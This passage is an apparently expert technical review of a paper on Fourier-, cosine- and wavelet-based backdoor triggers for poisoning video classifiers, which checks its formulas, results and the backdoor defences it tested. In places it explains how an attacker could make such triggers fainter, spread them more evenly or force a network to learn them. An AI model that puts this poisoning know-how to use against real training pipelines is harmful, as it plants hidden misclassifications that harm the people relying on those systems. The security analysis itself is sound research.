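Averaging either measure over the whole frame can hide a small, obvious trigger such as BadNet's white square. Li and colleagues therefore divided the frame into windows of 28 × 28 pixels, calculated both measures for each window, and averaged each window's results over the test set. The table gives the result for the worst window and the mean over all windows.

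| Trigger | PSNR, worst | PSNR, mean | SSIM, worst | SSIM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' Fourier trigger | 41.6 | 42.9 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| BadNet | 36.3 | 97.2 | 0.173 | 0.987 |
| Blend | 20.2 | 22.2 | 0.435 | 0.726 |
| SIG | 28.7 | 29.2 | 0.515 | 0.715 |
| WaNet | 34.3 | 38.8 | 0.842 | 0.933 |
| FTrojan | 47.4 | 48.0 | 0.982 | 0.991 |

The Fourier trigger's mean of 42.9 decibels is close to the calculated 43.3, and dark areas would cause a gap of about that size. So the printed δ and the standard Fourier formula give a trigger of the right overall strength.

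FTrojan is slightly fainter than the new trigger by both measures, and it puts the same pattern on every frame. Li and colleagues' version adds 30 to two cosine coefficients of each frame separately. An attacker can therefore make a trigger this hard to see without spreading it over time, so any advantage from doing so must be in evading the defences.

The figures for Blend and SIG in the paper's main table are swapped in its appendix. The table above follows the main text, which must be right about the worst windows. SIG changes a pixel by at most 20 grey levels, so its PSNR can't fall below 22.1 decibels, and the figure of 20.2 must be Blend's.

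Windows that BadNet's square doesn't touch are identical to the original, so their PSNR is infinite and the software evidently capped it. BadNet's mean of 97 decibels therefore doesn't measure how faint the trigger is. Its worst value, 36.3 decibels, is also odd, because the white square fills more than half of that window and should give about 9 decibels over a mid-grey picture. The SSIM of 0.173 reflects the damage much better.

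The reported PSNR also doesn't match the printed recipe at the bright top left corner. The mean for BadNet is what a grid of 64 separate windows would give with the square in one of them, so one window must contain that corner. With the Fourier trigger, the recipe should give that window a PSNR of about 39 decibels, but the lowest reported value is 41.6. The difference is modest and depends on which coefficients were chosen at random.

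### Is the trigger really spread over time?

Li and colleagues say that perturbing the coefficients spreads the change's energy across the entire video, and that only a combination of subtle patterns in consecutive frames can activate the backdoor. A single Fourier wave has the same energy in every frame, but the attack adds waves at ten consecutive temporal frequencies. These waves all start at the same point in their cycles and interfere with one another, so their combined energy varies from frame to frame.

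The four-frame example above shows this on a small scale. The waves from coefficients 1 and 2 both began at +1, so the first frame changed by 2. In the other frames, the waves were out of step and partly cancelled each other.

With ten consecutive frequencies and T frames, the energy of the pattern in frame t is proportional to

sin²(10πt/T) / sin²(πt/T).

At t = 0 this ratio takes its limiting value of 100, because ten waves in step have ten times the height of one wave and a hundred times its energy. The ratio then falls quickly. It rises again at the end of the clip because the waves repeat every T frames, which puts the last frame next to the first in the cycle. The results for T = 32 are as follows, counting frames from 0.

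| Frames | Share of the energy in each frame | Typical change to a pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 5.5 |
| 1 and 31 | 22.5% | 4.7 |
| 2 and 30 | 7.0% | 2.6 |
| The other 27 | 9.8% in all of them together | 1.1 or less |

About 90% of the trigger's energy lies in five of the clip's 32 frames, three at the start and two at the end. Ten waves contribute an average of 10 per frame, or 320 in total, and these five frames account for 289 of that. If the energy were spread evenly, each frame would hold 3.1% of it, with a typical change of 1.7 grey levels.

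The middle of the clip has almost no trigger, and the formula gives exactly zero for frame 16. In about half of the frames, the typical change is smaller than half a grey level, so rounding pixel values to whole numbers would erase much of the trigger there.

By this calculation, the first frame has a PSNR of only about 33 decibels. That is ten decibels worse than the whole clip and slightly worse than the worst window reported for WaNet, which Li and colleagues count among the more obvious triggers. An average over the clip cannot show this because it depends on the trigger's total energy, not on which frames contain it.

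The trigger is temporally distributed in that it is a single pattern defined over the whole clip, and it changes from frame to frame in a fixed way. But it is closer to a short burst at each end than to a faint signal running evenly through the video, which matters for any defence that inspects single frames.

An attacker could easily spread the trigger more evenly. Using a single temporal frequency would give the trigger the same energy in every frame. Using ten frequencies with random phases, by adding a different complex number of size δ to each coefficient, would do the same on average. Either change would keep the clip's PSNR about the same.

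### Cosine, wavelet and random versions

Li and colleagues tried three other transforms with the same three steps. Against SlowFast on UCF-101, all three had ASRs above 90%.

The cosine version uses δ = 50 and the same set of indices. Its waves are plain cosines, so there is no imaginary part to deal with. The smaller δ doesn't mean a fainter trigger, because software often scales the cosine transform differently. If it uses the common scaling that preserves energy exactly, the typical change is about 3.1 grey levels and the PSNR is 38 decibels, which makes this version stronger than the Fourier one. The energy collects at the start of the clip here too. With the standard cosine formula and indices 35 to 44, about 90% of it lies in the first four frames. (The printed cosine formula lacks the usual half-step offset of the frame and pixel positions.)

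Each wavelet, by contrast, covers only a small part of the clip. Li and colleagues use the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, also called Daubechies 1. Its transform divides the clip into blocks of two frames by two rows by two columns, and stores eight coefficients for the eight pixels of each block. One coefficient is a scaled average, and the other seven record differences between frames, rows and columns. Changing one block's coefficients affects only that block.

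The attacker adds δ = 10 to every coefficient with a temporal index from 12 to 21. Under the indexing Li and colleagues give, those coefficients belong to frames 12 to 21, so the other 22 frames of the clip stay unchanged.

Even within those ten frames, most of the change cancels out. Raising all eight coefficients of a block by 10 adds eight terms of size 10 / (2√2) to each pixel. At one pixel in the block, all eight terms are positive, which makes it 28 grey levels brighter. At each of the other seven, four terms are positive and four are negative, so they sum to zero. The trigger would then be a regular grid of brighter dots covering a quarter of the pixels in frames 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, rather than a faint change spread over the whole video.

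The program may instead have numbered the coefficients with all the averages first and all the differences after them, as wavelet software often does. In that case, indices 12 to 15 would affect frames 24 to 31, indices 16 to 21 would affect frames 0 to 11, and frames 12 to 23 would stay clean. Under either numbering, the wavelet trigger leaves a large part of the clip unchanged.

The random version replaces the waves with three square matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1, one each for time, height and width, and uses a δ of 30. The printed formula cannot describe what the program did, because none of the random numbers is negative, so nothing cancels. Adding 30 to each of 6,250 coefficients would raise the average pixel by more than 20,000 grey levels and turn the whole clip white. Li and colleagues may have used the matrices to calculate the coefficients and the inverse matrices to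 convert them back to pixels, which would give a pattern with both positive and negative values. The pattern's size and its spread over the frames would depend on the random numbers drawn.

### Indices that do not fit the clip

The most serious problem with the recipe is that Li and colleagues give the ten temporal indices as 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only indices 0 to 31. The same numbers appear in the conference version and in the longer version with the appendix. In another experiment, the first of the ten indices goes up to 90, which would require at least 100 frames.

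Several readings are possible, and each conflicts with something else in the paper.

| Reading | Where the energy lies | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The indices wrap round after 31, so 35 to 44 mean 3 to 12 | 90% in frames 0, 1, 2, 30 and 31 | A random matrix with 32 rows has no row 35, and its rows do not repeat |
| Indices 35 to 44 belong to the height of the frame, and time gets 25 random indices | 78% in frame 0 | Another experiment picks 85 random indices on each of the other two axes, too many for 32 frames |
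| The program extended the clip to 100 frames before the transform | 93% in the first ten of the 32 frames | The PSNR would be about 51 decibels, but the reported mean is 42.9 |

Wrapping is the most natural reading for the Fourier version, because a wave with 35 cycles in 32 frames has the same values at those frames as a wave with 3 cycles. But it makes the experiment with different starting indices hard to interpret. A starting index of 60 would give waves 28 to 31 and 0 to 5, which are among the slowest in the clip, yet Li and colleagues treat them as high frequencies.

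Every reading in the table puts most of the trigger's energy near the start of the clip or at its two ends, so the spread over time is uneven whichever reading is right. The unevenness comes from adding the same δ to a group of coefficients whose waves all start in step. An extension longer than 100 frames would widen the burst at the start. The calculation for 32 frames also holds for any ten neighbouring frequencies, because changing the first one alters how the stripes move but not the energy in each frame.

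The printed Fourier basis has two other errors. It writes each wave as e^(−ink/N), where n is the position along an axis, k is the index and N is the axis length, but omits the factor 2π that makes the wave complete k full cycles. It also omits the division by the total number of pixels, without which δ = 50,000 would change a pixel by up to 50,000 grey levels for a single coefficient. Since the reported PSNR matches the standard formula, these errors are probably in the write-up and not in the program. Leaving out only the 2π would still put about 80% of the energy in the first ten frames.

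The code would settle all of this, but neither the paper nor Li and colleagues' conference poster links to any. Anyone reproducing the attack has to choose how to interpret the indices, and should report the energy in each frame along with the PSNR.

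## How reliably do video classifiers learn such a trigger?

The networks learned the trigger whichever indices the program used. Li and colleagues trained four 3D convolutional networks for ten epochs on each of three datasets. They added the Fourier trigger to 20% of the training samples in each class and relabelled those samples as class 0. The table gives clean accuracy without and with poisoning, then the ASR, all in per cent.

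| Network | UCF-101, accuracy | ASR | HMDB-51, accuracy | ASR | GSL, accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0 | 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8 | 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6 | 99.9 |
| R(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9 | 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1 | 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3 | 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8 | 100.0 |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5 | 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0 | 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2 | 99.5 |

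The attack success rate (ASR) is above 95% in ten of the twelve cases, and both exceptions are on HMDB-51. The size of HMDB-51 probably doesn't explain them, because 50 sign-language classes of average size hold about 6,600 clips, nearly as many as HMDB-51.

Poisoning lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but some models lost much more. R(2+1)D lost 7.5 points on UCF-101, and I3D lost 7.6 on HMDB-51. On the sign-language data, SlowFast lost 5.7 points, which more than doubled its error rate, from 4.7% to 10.4%. A company that trains only on the poisoned data might not notice even these larger drops, because it has no clean network for comparison.

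In Li and colleagues' tests of SlowFast on UCF-101, the Fourier trigger lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 1.0 for BadNet, 1.2 for Blend, 0.7 for SIG and 2.5 for WaNet. They nevertheless describe the drop as subtle, especially next to image attacks such as BadNet. Only FTrojan lowered accuracy more, by 7.9 points. FTrojan and the Fourier trigger are also the two faintest of the six triggers. If the network can barely distinguish clips with a trigger from clips without one, it may assign some ordinary clips to the target class, but the paper has no breakdown of the errors that would confirm this.

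### Other transforms and a transformer

The cosine and wavelet versions worked at least as well. The table shows the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, then the ASR in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Cosine | Wavelet |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, SlowFast | +1.2 / 97.5 | −1.5 / 99.7 |
| UCF-101, R(2+1)D | −9.6 / 98.7 | −9.8 / 99.0 |
| UCF-101, S3D | −0.6 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 99.9 |
| UCF-101, I3D | +0.2 / 98.2 | −3.3 / 99.9 |
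| HMDB-51, SlowFast | −1.0 / 97.1 | −0.9 / 97.3 |
| HMDB-51, R(2+1)D | −10.3 / 96.5 | −8.6 / 99.3 |
| HMDB-51, S3D | 0.0 / 97.7 | −1.4 / 98.8 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | −0.9 / 96.8 | −1.7 / 99.4 |

The attack worked well here on I3D with HMDB-51, the weakest case for the Fourier trigger. The cosine trigger may succeed partly because the usual scaling makes it nearly twice as large as the Fourier one. The wavelet trigger leaves at least 12 of the 32 frames unchanged but still had the highest ASR of the three versions in five of the eight cases, so a trigger evidently doesn't have to run through the whole clip for a network to learn it.

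Almost every version of the attack greatly reduced R(2+1)D's accuracy. The exception was the Fourier trigger on HMDB-51, which reduced it by only 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues tested the random version only against SlowFast on UCF-101 because their code for it was slow. The attack success rate was 90.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 78.7%.

They also attacked TimeSformer, a transformer, on UCF-101. After five epochs of training, the Fourier trigger had an ASR of 97.8% and the cosine trigger 99.9%, with clean accuracies of 93.2% and 92.2%. They give no accuracy for an unpoisoned TimeSformer, so the attack's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

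TimeSformer takes only eight frames, so its clips have only eight temporal frequencies. If the ten frequency indices were kept and wrapped round, they would cover all eight frequencies, two of them twice. Added together, these waves would mostly cancel after the first frame, leaving about 89% of the trigger's energy in that frame. The result may therefore be weak evidence on whether a transformer can learn a pattern spread over time. Li and colleagues do not report this calculation or the later ones in this section, which follow from the printed settings.

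### How much poison does the attack need?

Li and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned samples on UCF-101 from 1% to 40%. With 5% of samples poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% for SlowFast and R(2+1)D. With 1%, it was about 80% for R(2+1)D, and the other networks hardly learned the backdoor.

Poisoning even 1% of the clips in UCF-101 gives the target class about one false clip for every genuine one, and poisoning 5% gives it about five. Zhao and colleagues needed only 30 clips for their clean-label attack, but they optimised the patch on a copy of the victim's network.

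According to Li and colleagues, R(2+1)D is more susceptible because it learns the backdoor before the normal task. They base this on its accuracy and ASR over the first five epochs. R(2+1)D also had the lowest clean accuracy of the four networks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. After ten epochs, it may simply have learned too little about the actions for that learning to compete much with the trigger.

All of these attacks make the classifier assign triggered videos from every other class to one target class. The sign-language example, in which "help" becomes "fine", would need a backdoor that works on a single source class. Li and colleagues did not try this, and they say there may be too few poisoned samples for a network to learn it. The full sign-language dataset has about 130 recordings per gloss, so poisoning a fifth of one gloss would yield only 26 poisoned samples.

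### How strong must the trigger be?

An attacker can strengthen the Fourier trigger by raising δ or by changing more coefficients. With 20% of the samples poisoned, Li and colleagues tried five values of δ from 50 to 500,000, each ten times the last. The ASR rose with each increase, mostly between 5,000 and 500,000. They conclude that choosing δ is straightforward, because a larger value gives a stronger attack.

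A larger value also makes the trigger easier to see. The typical change to a pixel is proportional to δ:

| δ | Typical change, in grey levels | PSNR, in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 63 |
| 50,000 | 1.7 | 43 |
| 500,000 | 17 | 23 |

Of the five values, only 50,000 is both effective and hard to see, which limits the choice. At 5,000, rounding pixel values to whole numbers would erase nearly all of the trigger. At 500,000, the PSNR would be far below the mean of 38.8 decibels for WaNet, which Li and colleagues count among the more obvious triggers.

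Choosing the number of coefficients involves the same trade-off. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the samples and used from 5 to 85 random indices on each of the two spatial axes. With 25 indices per axis, or 625 coefficients at each temporal frequency, R(2+1)D and SlowFast reached about 80%. S3D learned the backdoor only with 85 per axis, or 7,225 coefficients. Using that many would raise the typical change to about 6 grey levels and lower the PSNR to about 33 decibels.

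The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the results of the poisoning-rate experiment. Both experiments include a run with 5% of the samples poisoned, 25 indices per axis, δ = 50,000 and temporal indices 35 to 44, but SlowFast and R(2+1)D had an ASR above 90% in the poisoning-rate experiment and about 80% in the other. The random choice of spatial indices or the randomness of training may account for the gap. Either way, a single run can be off by ten points or more at this poisoning rate, and the tables give no spread over repeated runs. Small differences in the tables, such as SlowFast's gain of 1.2 points after cosine poisoning, are therefore too small to interpret.

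### Which frequencies work?

Li and colleagues also trained networks with ten consecutive frequencies starting at index 5, 15, 35, 60 or 90. The attack weakened as the starting index rose, except on R(2+1)D, and they put the useful range at 0 to 50. They reason that low frequencies carry the large shapes in a picture and high frequencies carry fine detail, so changing the low ones stands out more.

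This explanation fits spatial frequencies better than temporal ones. In a Fourier transform of T frames, the fastest wave has index T/2, and waves with higher indices get slower again. So indices 90 to 99 would be among the fastest only if the transform covered about 200 frames.

The decline would make sense if the ten indices ran along the height of the frame. With 224 rows, index 90 gives stripes whose crests are less than three pixels apart, which a network could easily miss. But that reading conflicts with the experiment on the number of coefficients, which used 85 random indices per axis. The results show that some bands are harder to learn than others, but it is unclear what kind of band was varied.

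### Dropping frames and distorting the picture

In the main experiments, the attacker adds the trigger after the software has chosen the frames. Li and colleagues also tested adding it beforehand. They put the trigger on 32-frame clips, reduced these to 16 frames and trained S3D on the result. On UCF-101 the ASR was 96.4%, compared with 96.9% without the reduction, and clean accuracy was 91.0%.

The reduction was mild. If the software drops every second frame, it removes half of the trigger's energy but also half of the clip, so the typical change to a pixel stays the same. About 90% of the remaining energy would be in two or three frames. The network also trained on clips reduced in this way, so it could learn whatever pattern remained.

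An attacker who doesn't know how the classifier samples frames would have to put the trigger on the whole video, which in UCF-101 averages about 180 frames. With the same ten consecutive frequencies, about 90% of the trigger's energy would lie in the first and last 18 frames. Hammoud and colleagues sample their 32 frames densely from one stretch of the video, and a stretch from the middle would contain almost none of the trigger. Spreading the energy evenly would avoid this, but nobody has reported a test on full-length videos.

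Li and colleagues also distorted the test clips in six ways. The table shows how many percentage points the clean accuracy and the ASR fell under each distortion. A minus sign means the ASR rose.

| Distortion | Loss of clean accuracy | Loss of ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 17.88 | −1.04 |
| Rotation | 33.13 | −0.45 |
| Blurring | 28.78 | −1.19 |
| Compression | 7.15 | 3.28 |
| Noise | 4.33 | 5.31 |
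| Brightening | 5.81 | 5.78 |

The backdoor survived all six distortions, which the paper attributes to the network overfitting to the trigger. The paper does not name the network or say how strong the distortions were.

Surprisingly, the ASR went up with blurring, even though the blur was strong enough to take 29 points off the accuracy. The attacker picks the spatial indices at random, so most of the waves are fine stripes only a few pixels wide, and a blur that strong should remove most of them.

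One possible reason is that the network falls back on class 0 when it can't recognise the action, since about a fifth of the training set belongs to that class once 20% of the samples are relabelled. Blurred or rotated clips would then often get the target label whether or not they contained the trigger. The share of blurred clips without a trigger that the network assigns to class 0 would settle this, but Li and colleagues do not report it. The figures for cropping, rotation and blurring are therefore weak evidence that the trigger itself survives.

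### "Collateral damage"

Li and colleagues found that their backdoor responds to triggers other than its own, which a backdoor is not supposed to do. They call this effect collateral damage. They trained four networks on UCF-101 with temporal indices 35 to 44, then tested them with triggers at different temporal indices but the same spatial indices and δ. Lower frequencies set off the backdoor in all four networks. At higher frequencies the ASR gradually fell, though for SlowFast it dropped quickly once the frequency passed 50, and for R(2+1)D it stayed high.

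Part of this is expected, because a trigger that starts at index 30 shares indices 35 to 39, half of the original trigger. Triggers whose starts are ten or more apart have no indices in common. If the indices wrap round after 31, however, a start at 5 shares eight of the ten frequencies with the original, and a start at 67 gives exactly the same trigger as a start at 35, so the ASR should have recovered at 67. Li and colleagues mention no such recovery, which is evidence against wrapping.

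They attribute the responses to distant frequencies to the last step of the method, which cuts off pixel values at 0 and 255. This slightly changes all the coefficients, including those the attacker left alone. Clips poisoned at any frequency would share these changes, which the network may have learned to link to the target class.

Taking the magnitude of the complex pixel values would also have this effect. The effect would be complete in black areas, because a pixel's new value there is just the magnitude of the pattern, which is the same for every starting frequency. But most of a normal video is neither black nor white. On a pixel of medium brightness, the magnitude step changes the value by a few hundredths of a grey level, and the cut-off doesn't change it at all. The magnitude step also can't be the only cause of the collateral damage, because the cosine trigger, which has no imaginary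 part, produced it too, mostly at middle frequencies.

### What the shifted triggers have in common

A simpler explanation is that the network never learned the temporal frequency. For ten consecutive frequencies starting at k, the part of the trigger that depends on time is

e^(2πikt/T) · (1 + e^(2πit/T) + … + e^(2πi·9t/T)).

The sum in brackets sets the trigger's strength in each frame and does not contain k. The factor in front always has magnitude 1, so changing k only shifts the stripes. In the first frame (t = 0), that factor equals 1, so the stripes don't shift.

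Two triggers with no frequency in common can therefore have the same first frame, pixel for pixel. By the earlier calculation for 32 frames, that frame holds 31% of the energy. In the other frames, the triggers have stripes of the same width and direction, with the same burst at the ends of the clip. A network that had learned to detect this texture, or only the pattern in the first frame, would respond to both. (If the ten indices belonged to the height of the frame, the stripes would change, but the timing of the burst would not.)

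This can't be the full explanation, because SlowFast did stop responding at high frequencies. Its filters cover several frames at once, so how the stripes shift between the first few frames probably affects its response. R(2+1)D filters each frame spatially before it combines frames, which could explain why the frequency made so little difference. But S3D splits its filters in a similar way, and Li and colleagues do not single it out.

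A third possibility is that the network assigns any clip with an unusual texture to the target class, class 0. The distortion tests provide some evidence against this. Adding noise lowered clean accuracy by only 4.3 points, so noise alone cannot have moved many correctly classified clips to that class.

Because the trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the video, a few changes at test time could separate these explanations without any new training:

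- Add only the first frame of the pattern and leave the other 31 frames clean. If the backdoor still responds, it does not need a pattern spread over time. Hammoud and colleagues ran single-frame tests of this kind with image triggers.
- Put the first frame's pattern on every frame, scaled to the strength that the trigger normally has there. This keeps the stripes and the burst but removes the movement.
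- Shuffle the frames of the pattern before adding it, and leave the video in order. Shuffling the finished clip would disturb the action as well and confuse the result.
- Keep the temporal frequencies and choose new spatial indices. If the ASR collapses, the network depends on the particular stripes.

One could test the clipping explanation by compressing the brightness of all the videos to a middle range before adding the trigger, so that hardly any pixel reaches 0 or 255, and then retraining. If collateral damage remained, clipping would not be the cause.

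Some triggers have a control of this sort built in. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process streams of brief events. Its trigger only moves events in time, so the sum over time is exactly the same with and without the trigger.

An attacker could also force the network to learn the frequency by adapting Nguyen and Tran's noise mode for WaNet. The attacker would add correctly labelled clips with the same stripes at other temporal frequencies to the training set, so that only the secret frequencies lead to the target class. If the ASR stayed high, the network would have learned something that exists only over time. Li and colleagues did not try this, but they mention noise mode and suspect that a backdoor without it is easier to detect.

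## What do backdoor defences assume about time?

Li and colleagues argue that their trigger evades defences that examine frames one at a time. But all eight defences they tested come from research on still images, so anyone applying them to a clip must decide how to handle the time axis. For some defences, that decision determines whether the defender can find the trigger.

The choice of defence depends on whether the defender has a finished network to search or repair, a training set to filter, or new clips to check as they arrive. Abbasi and colleagues note that tools for reconstructing triggers work well against reusable patches but poorly when the trigger differs from one input to the next. The Fourier trigger is almost the same for every video, so in that respect it should be easy to reconstruct.

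### Searching a finished network for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed trigger inversion, which needs only the network and some clean images. It searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify images of every other class as, for example, "waving". In an ordinary network, that change is large. In a network with a backdoor that targets "waving", the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger.

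1. The defender picks a class t and treats it as the possible target. The aim is to find a mask m and a pattern Δ that give clean images x the label t when combined as x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. Zhao and colleagues' attacker used the same formula with a fixed mask of zeros and ones. Here the search chooses the mask too, and its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The search minimises ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|. Here ℓ is the network's loss for class t, |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how much the size of the mask counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as they go, so that over 99% of the images get the label t.
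3. The defender repeats the search for every class and checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest.

The anomaly index makes this comparison. If s is the size of one class's mask,

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

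Suppose seven classes have masks of size 15, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 65, and the distances from it are 50, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15. The median of those distances is 10, so the smallest mask has an index of 50 / 14.8 = 3.4 and its class counts as a target. The largest mask has an index of only 1.0. The sample output on the code page for *Neural Cleanse* looks much the same: in a backdoored traffic-sign network, the median is 64.5, the smallest mask is 16.1 and the index is 3.65. (The MAD of 13.2 printed there already includes the constant.)

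Li and colleagues instead take the reciprocal of each mask's size before calculating the index, and their description leaves out the constant. The seven masks above would then give an index of 25 instead of 3.4. Without the constant, a threshold of 2 is also easier to exceed, since it equals about 1.35 standard deviations for normally distributed data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses the same kind of reciprocal on images, with a threshold of 7. Indices from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

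The index also depends on how many classes the defender searches. Because each search takes a lot of computation, Li and colleagues searched only the first ten classes of UCF-101, which include the target. A real defender wouldn't know that those ten included the target. Wang and colleagues start a search for every class but stop it early, then finish only the searches for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

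When there are few classes of similar size, the MAD can be close to zero, so tiny differences produce a large index. *Temporal Poisoning* avoids this by setting a minimum MAD of 5% of the median.

### What the search may vary on a clip

For an image, the defender uses one mask and one pattern. For a 32-frame clip, the defender can copy both to every frame or let them change over time.

| What may change from frame to frame | Unknown values for frames of 224 × 224 pixels |
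|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,704 |
| The pattern, but not the mask | 4,867,072 |
| The pattern and the mask | 6,422,528 |

Li and colleagues do not say which version they used. This is the most important detail missing from their tests of trigger inversion, because the top version can find only patterns that stay the same throughout the clip.

The defender must also choose how to measure size. Wang and colleagues add up the mask values, whereas Li and colleagues count the pixels with a non-zero value. For a white square, the two measures agree: BadNet's square has a size of 441 per frame by either. For the Fourier trigger they differ enormously. Changing a mid-grey pixel by 1.7 levels takes a mask value of about 0.014, which adds up to at most about 690 per frame, but the number of altered pixels could be as high as 50,176. (These sizes, and the other calculations about the Fourier trigger in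 this section, follow from the printed settings. Li and colleagues do not report them.)

Counting pixels can therefore make a faint trigger seem very large, even if it never changes over time. Wang and colleagues had trouble with large triggers on images too. On traffic signs, their index fell below 2 once the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture.

### TABOR and PT-RED

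*TABOR* (2019) adds four penalties to the search to steer it away from patterns that fool the network but are unrelated to a backdoor. Two of them penalise masks that are too large or too scattered. Another uses the fact that the network should classify an image correctly once the trigger is removed. The penalty on scattered masks suits a trigger such as a sticker in a corner, but it also steers the search away from any trigger that covers the whole picture, whether or not that trigger varies over time.

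PT-RED, the method in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), doesn't use a mask. It looks for the smallest pattern v that, when added to images of one class, makes the model classify most of them, for example 80%, as another. Each ordered pair of classes needs a separate search, so UCF-101 needs 10,100. An unusually small v suggests a backdoor between those two classes.

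The Fourier trigger works by adding a pattern. Li and colleagues measure the size of v by its l₂ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. By that measure, the Fourier trigger is about a seventh the size of BadNet's white square on a mid-grey video. If PT-RED let v change over time, its search space could therefore include a very small pattern that works, although the optimisation would still have to find it.

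For visible triggers, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a variant that fixes a square window and measures how many images a pattern inside it can move to another class. It repeats this for several window sizes. On video, the defender would also have to choose how long each window lasts.

### Blending clips at test time

An operator can test a single input without knowing the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with many clean images and compares the network's predictions. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets various labels. When the same 8 carries the trigger, every blend gets the attacker's label, 7.

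The test measures this with entropy. If the network gives class i the probability pᵢ, the entropy of its prediction is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 when one class has probability 1, and about 6.7 when 101 classes are equally likely. The defender averages the entropy over all the blends and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean inputs. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold so that 1% of clean images raised a false alarm, while Li and colleagues allowed false alarms on 15% of clean clips.

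On video, STRIP can blend two clips frame by frame, which preserves how the trigger changes over time. If each clip gets equal weight, the trigger keeps its form at half its strength. Averaging each clip into a still picture before blending would instead remove anything that cancels out over time. So if STRIP misses a trigger with frame-by-frame blending, the reason can't be that the blending discarded the trigger's timing.

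The Fourier trigger may escape detection because it is faint. At half strength, it changes a typical pixel by less than one grey level, while a white square still stands out by dozens of levels. Blending can hide even a visible trigger. *MISA* (2021) shows cases where a clean image with white pixels in the right place cancels the trigger, and others where triggered images have higher entropy than clean ones.

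### Looking for poisoned clips in the training set

A company that has the training set can examine how the network represents each clip. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method. The network assigns genuine clips to the target class because of the action and poisoned clips because of the trigger, so the two groups may have different features, the values the network calculates just before its final layer.

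Li and colleagues reduced these features to ten numbers per clip and split the class into two clusters. The method treats the smaller cluster as poison if the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated, is above 0.1. The score is the average over all clips of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a clip's average distance to the other clips in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the clips in the other cluster.

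Treating the smaller cluster as the poison works only if most of the class is genuine. In Li and colleagues' experiments on UCF-101, the target class contains about twenty poisoned clips for every genuine one. A defender who separated the two groups perfectly would therefore remove the genuine clips and keep the poisoned ones. This would happen with any trigger at that poisoning rate.

Spectral signatures, which Li and colleagues did not test, also use the features of one class. According to *Temporal Poisoning*, the defender subtracts the average feature vector, finds the direction in which the clips vary most, and scores each clip by its squared position along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring clips, up to 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned clips. If 95% of the class were poisoned, this rule would remove the whole class.

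Both methods need one list of features per clip. Video networks often produce this list by averaging over time before the final layer, as SlowFast does. The defender could instead keep the features of each time step, but the lists would be much longer and finding clusters in them would require more clips.

### Repairing the network

Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean clips through the network, removes the least active neurons and briefly trains the rest on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Li and colleagues removed 10% of the neurons in one layer of SlowFast. The defender has to reduce each neuron's activity over a clip to one number, usually its average over the frames. A neuron that responds strongly to one brief moment of a real action may then look inactive.

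A backdoor can also involve more neurons than are needed to activate it. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their response to the recovered trigger and found that the top 1% were enough to activate the backdoor, but they had to remove about 30% to disable it in a traffic-sign network.

Their other repair is unlearning, in which they add the recovered trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and continue training. One pass over a small dataset, with the trigger on a fifth of the images, brought the ASR below 7% in all six networks they tested. Training on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four networks with BadNet backdoors. Li and colleagues used the same approach on video, with patterns recovered by PT-RED on 30% of the clean data.

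Unlearning and trigger-guided pruning work only if the recovered pattern and the real trigger affect the network in similar ways. In one face-recognition network, Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons and reduced the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the real trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. Unlearning did better, reducing the real trigger's ASR to 3.7%. But if a defender recovers a constant pattern from a video network, teaching the network to ignore it may still leave a trigger that changes over time intact.

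Neural attention distillation doesn't require a recovered trigger. The defender trains a copy of the network on clean data and uses it as a teacher. The original network then learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the input each of the teacher's layers responds most strongly. A video network's maps have a time axis, so the defender must decide whether to match them at each time step or match only their average over time. Li and colleagues matched three layers of SlowFast but do not say how they handled the time axis.

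Decoupled training defends a network by splitting its training into three stages. The network first learns features without labels, so nothing links the trigger to the target class. The defender then trains the final layers with labels, and lastly retrains the whole network, relying on the labels that seem most credible. Li and colleagues simplified this to save computation. They trained their network for five epochs to predict how far each video had been rotated, trained the final layers for five more, and skipped the last stage. A network can often predict the rotation from a single frame, so this task does little to teach it about movement.

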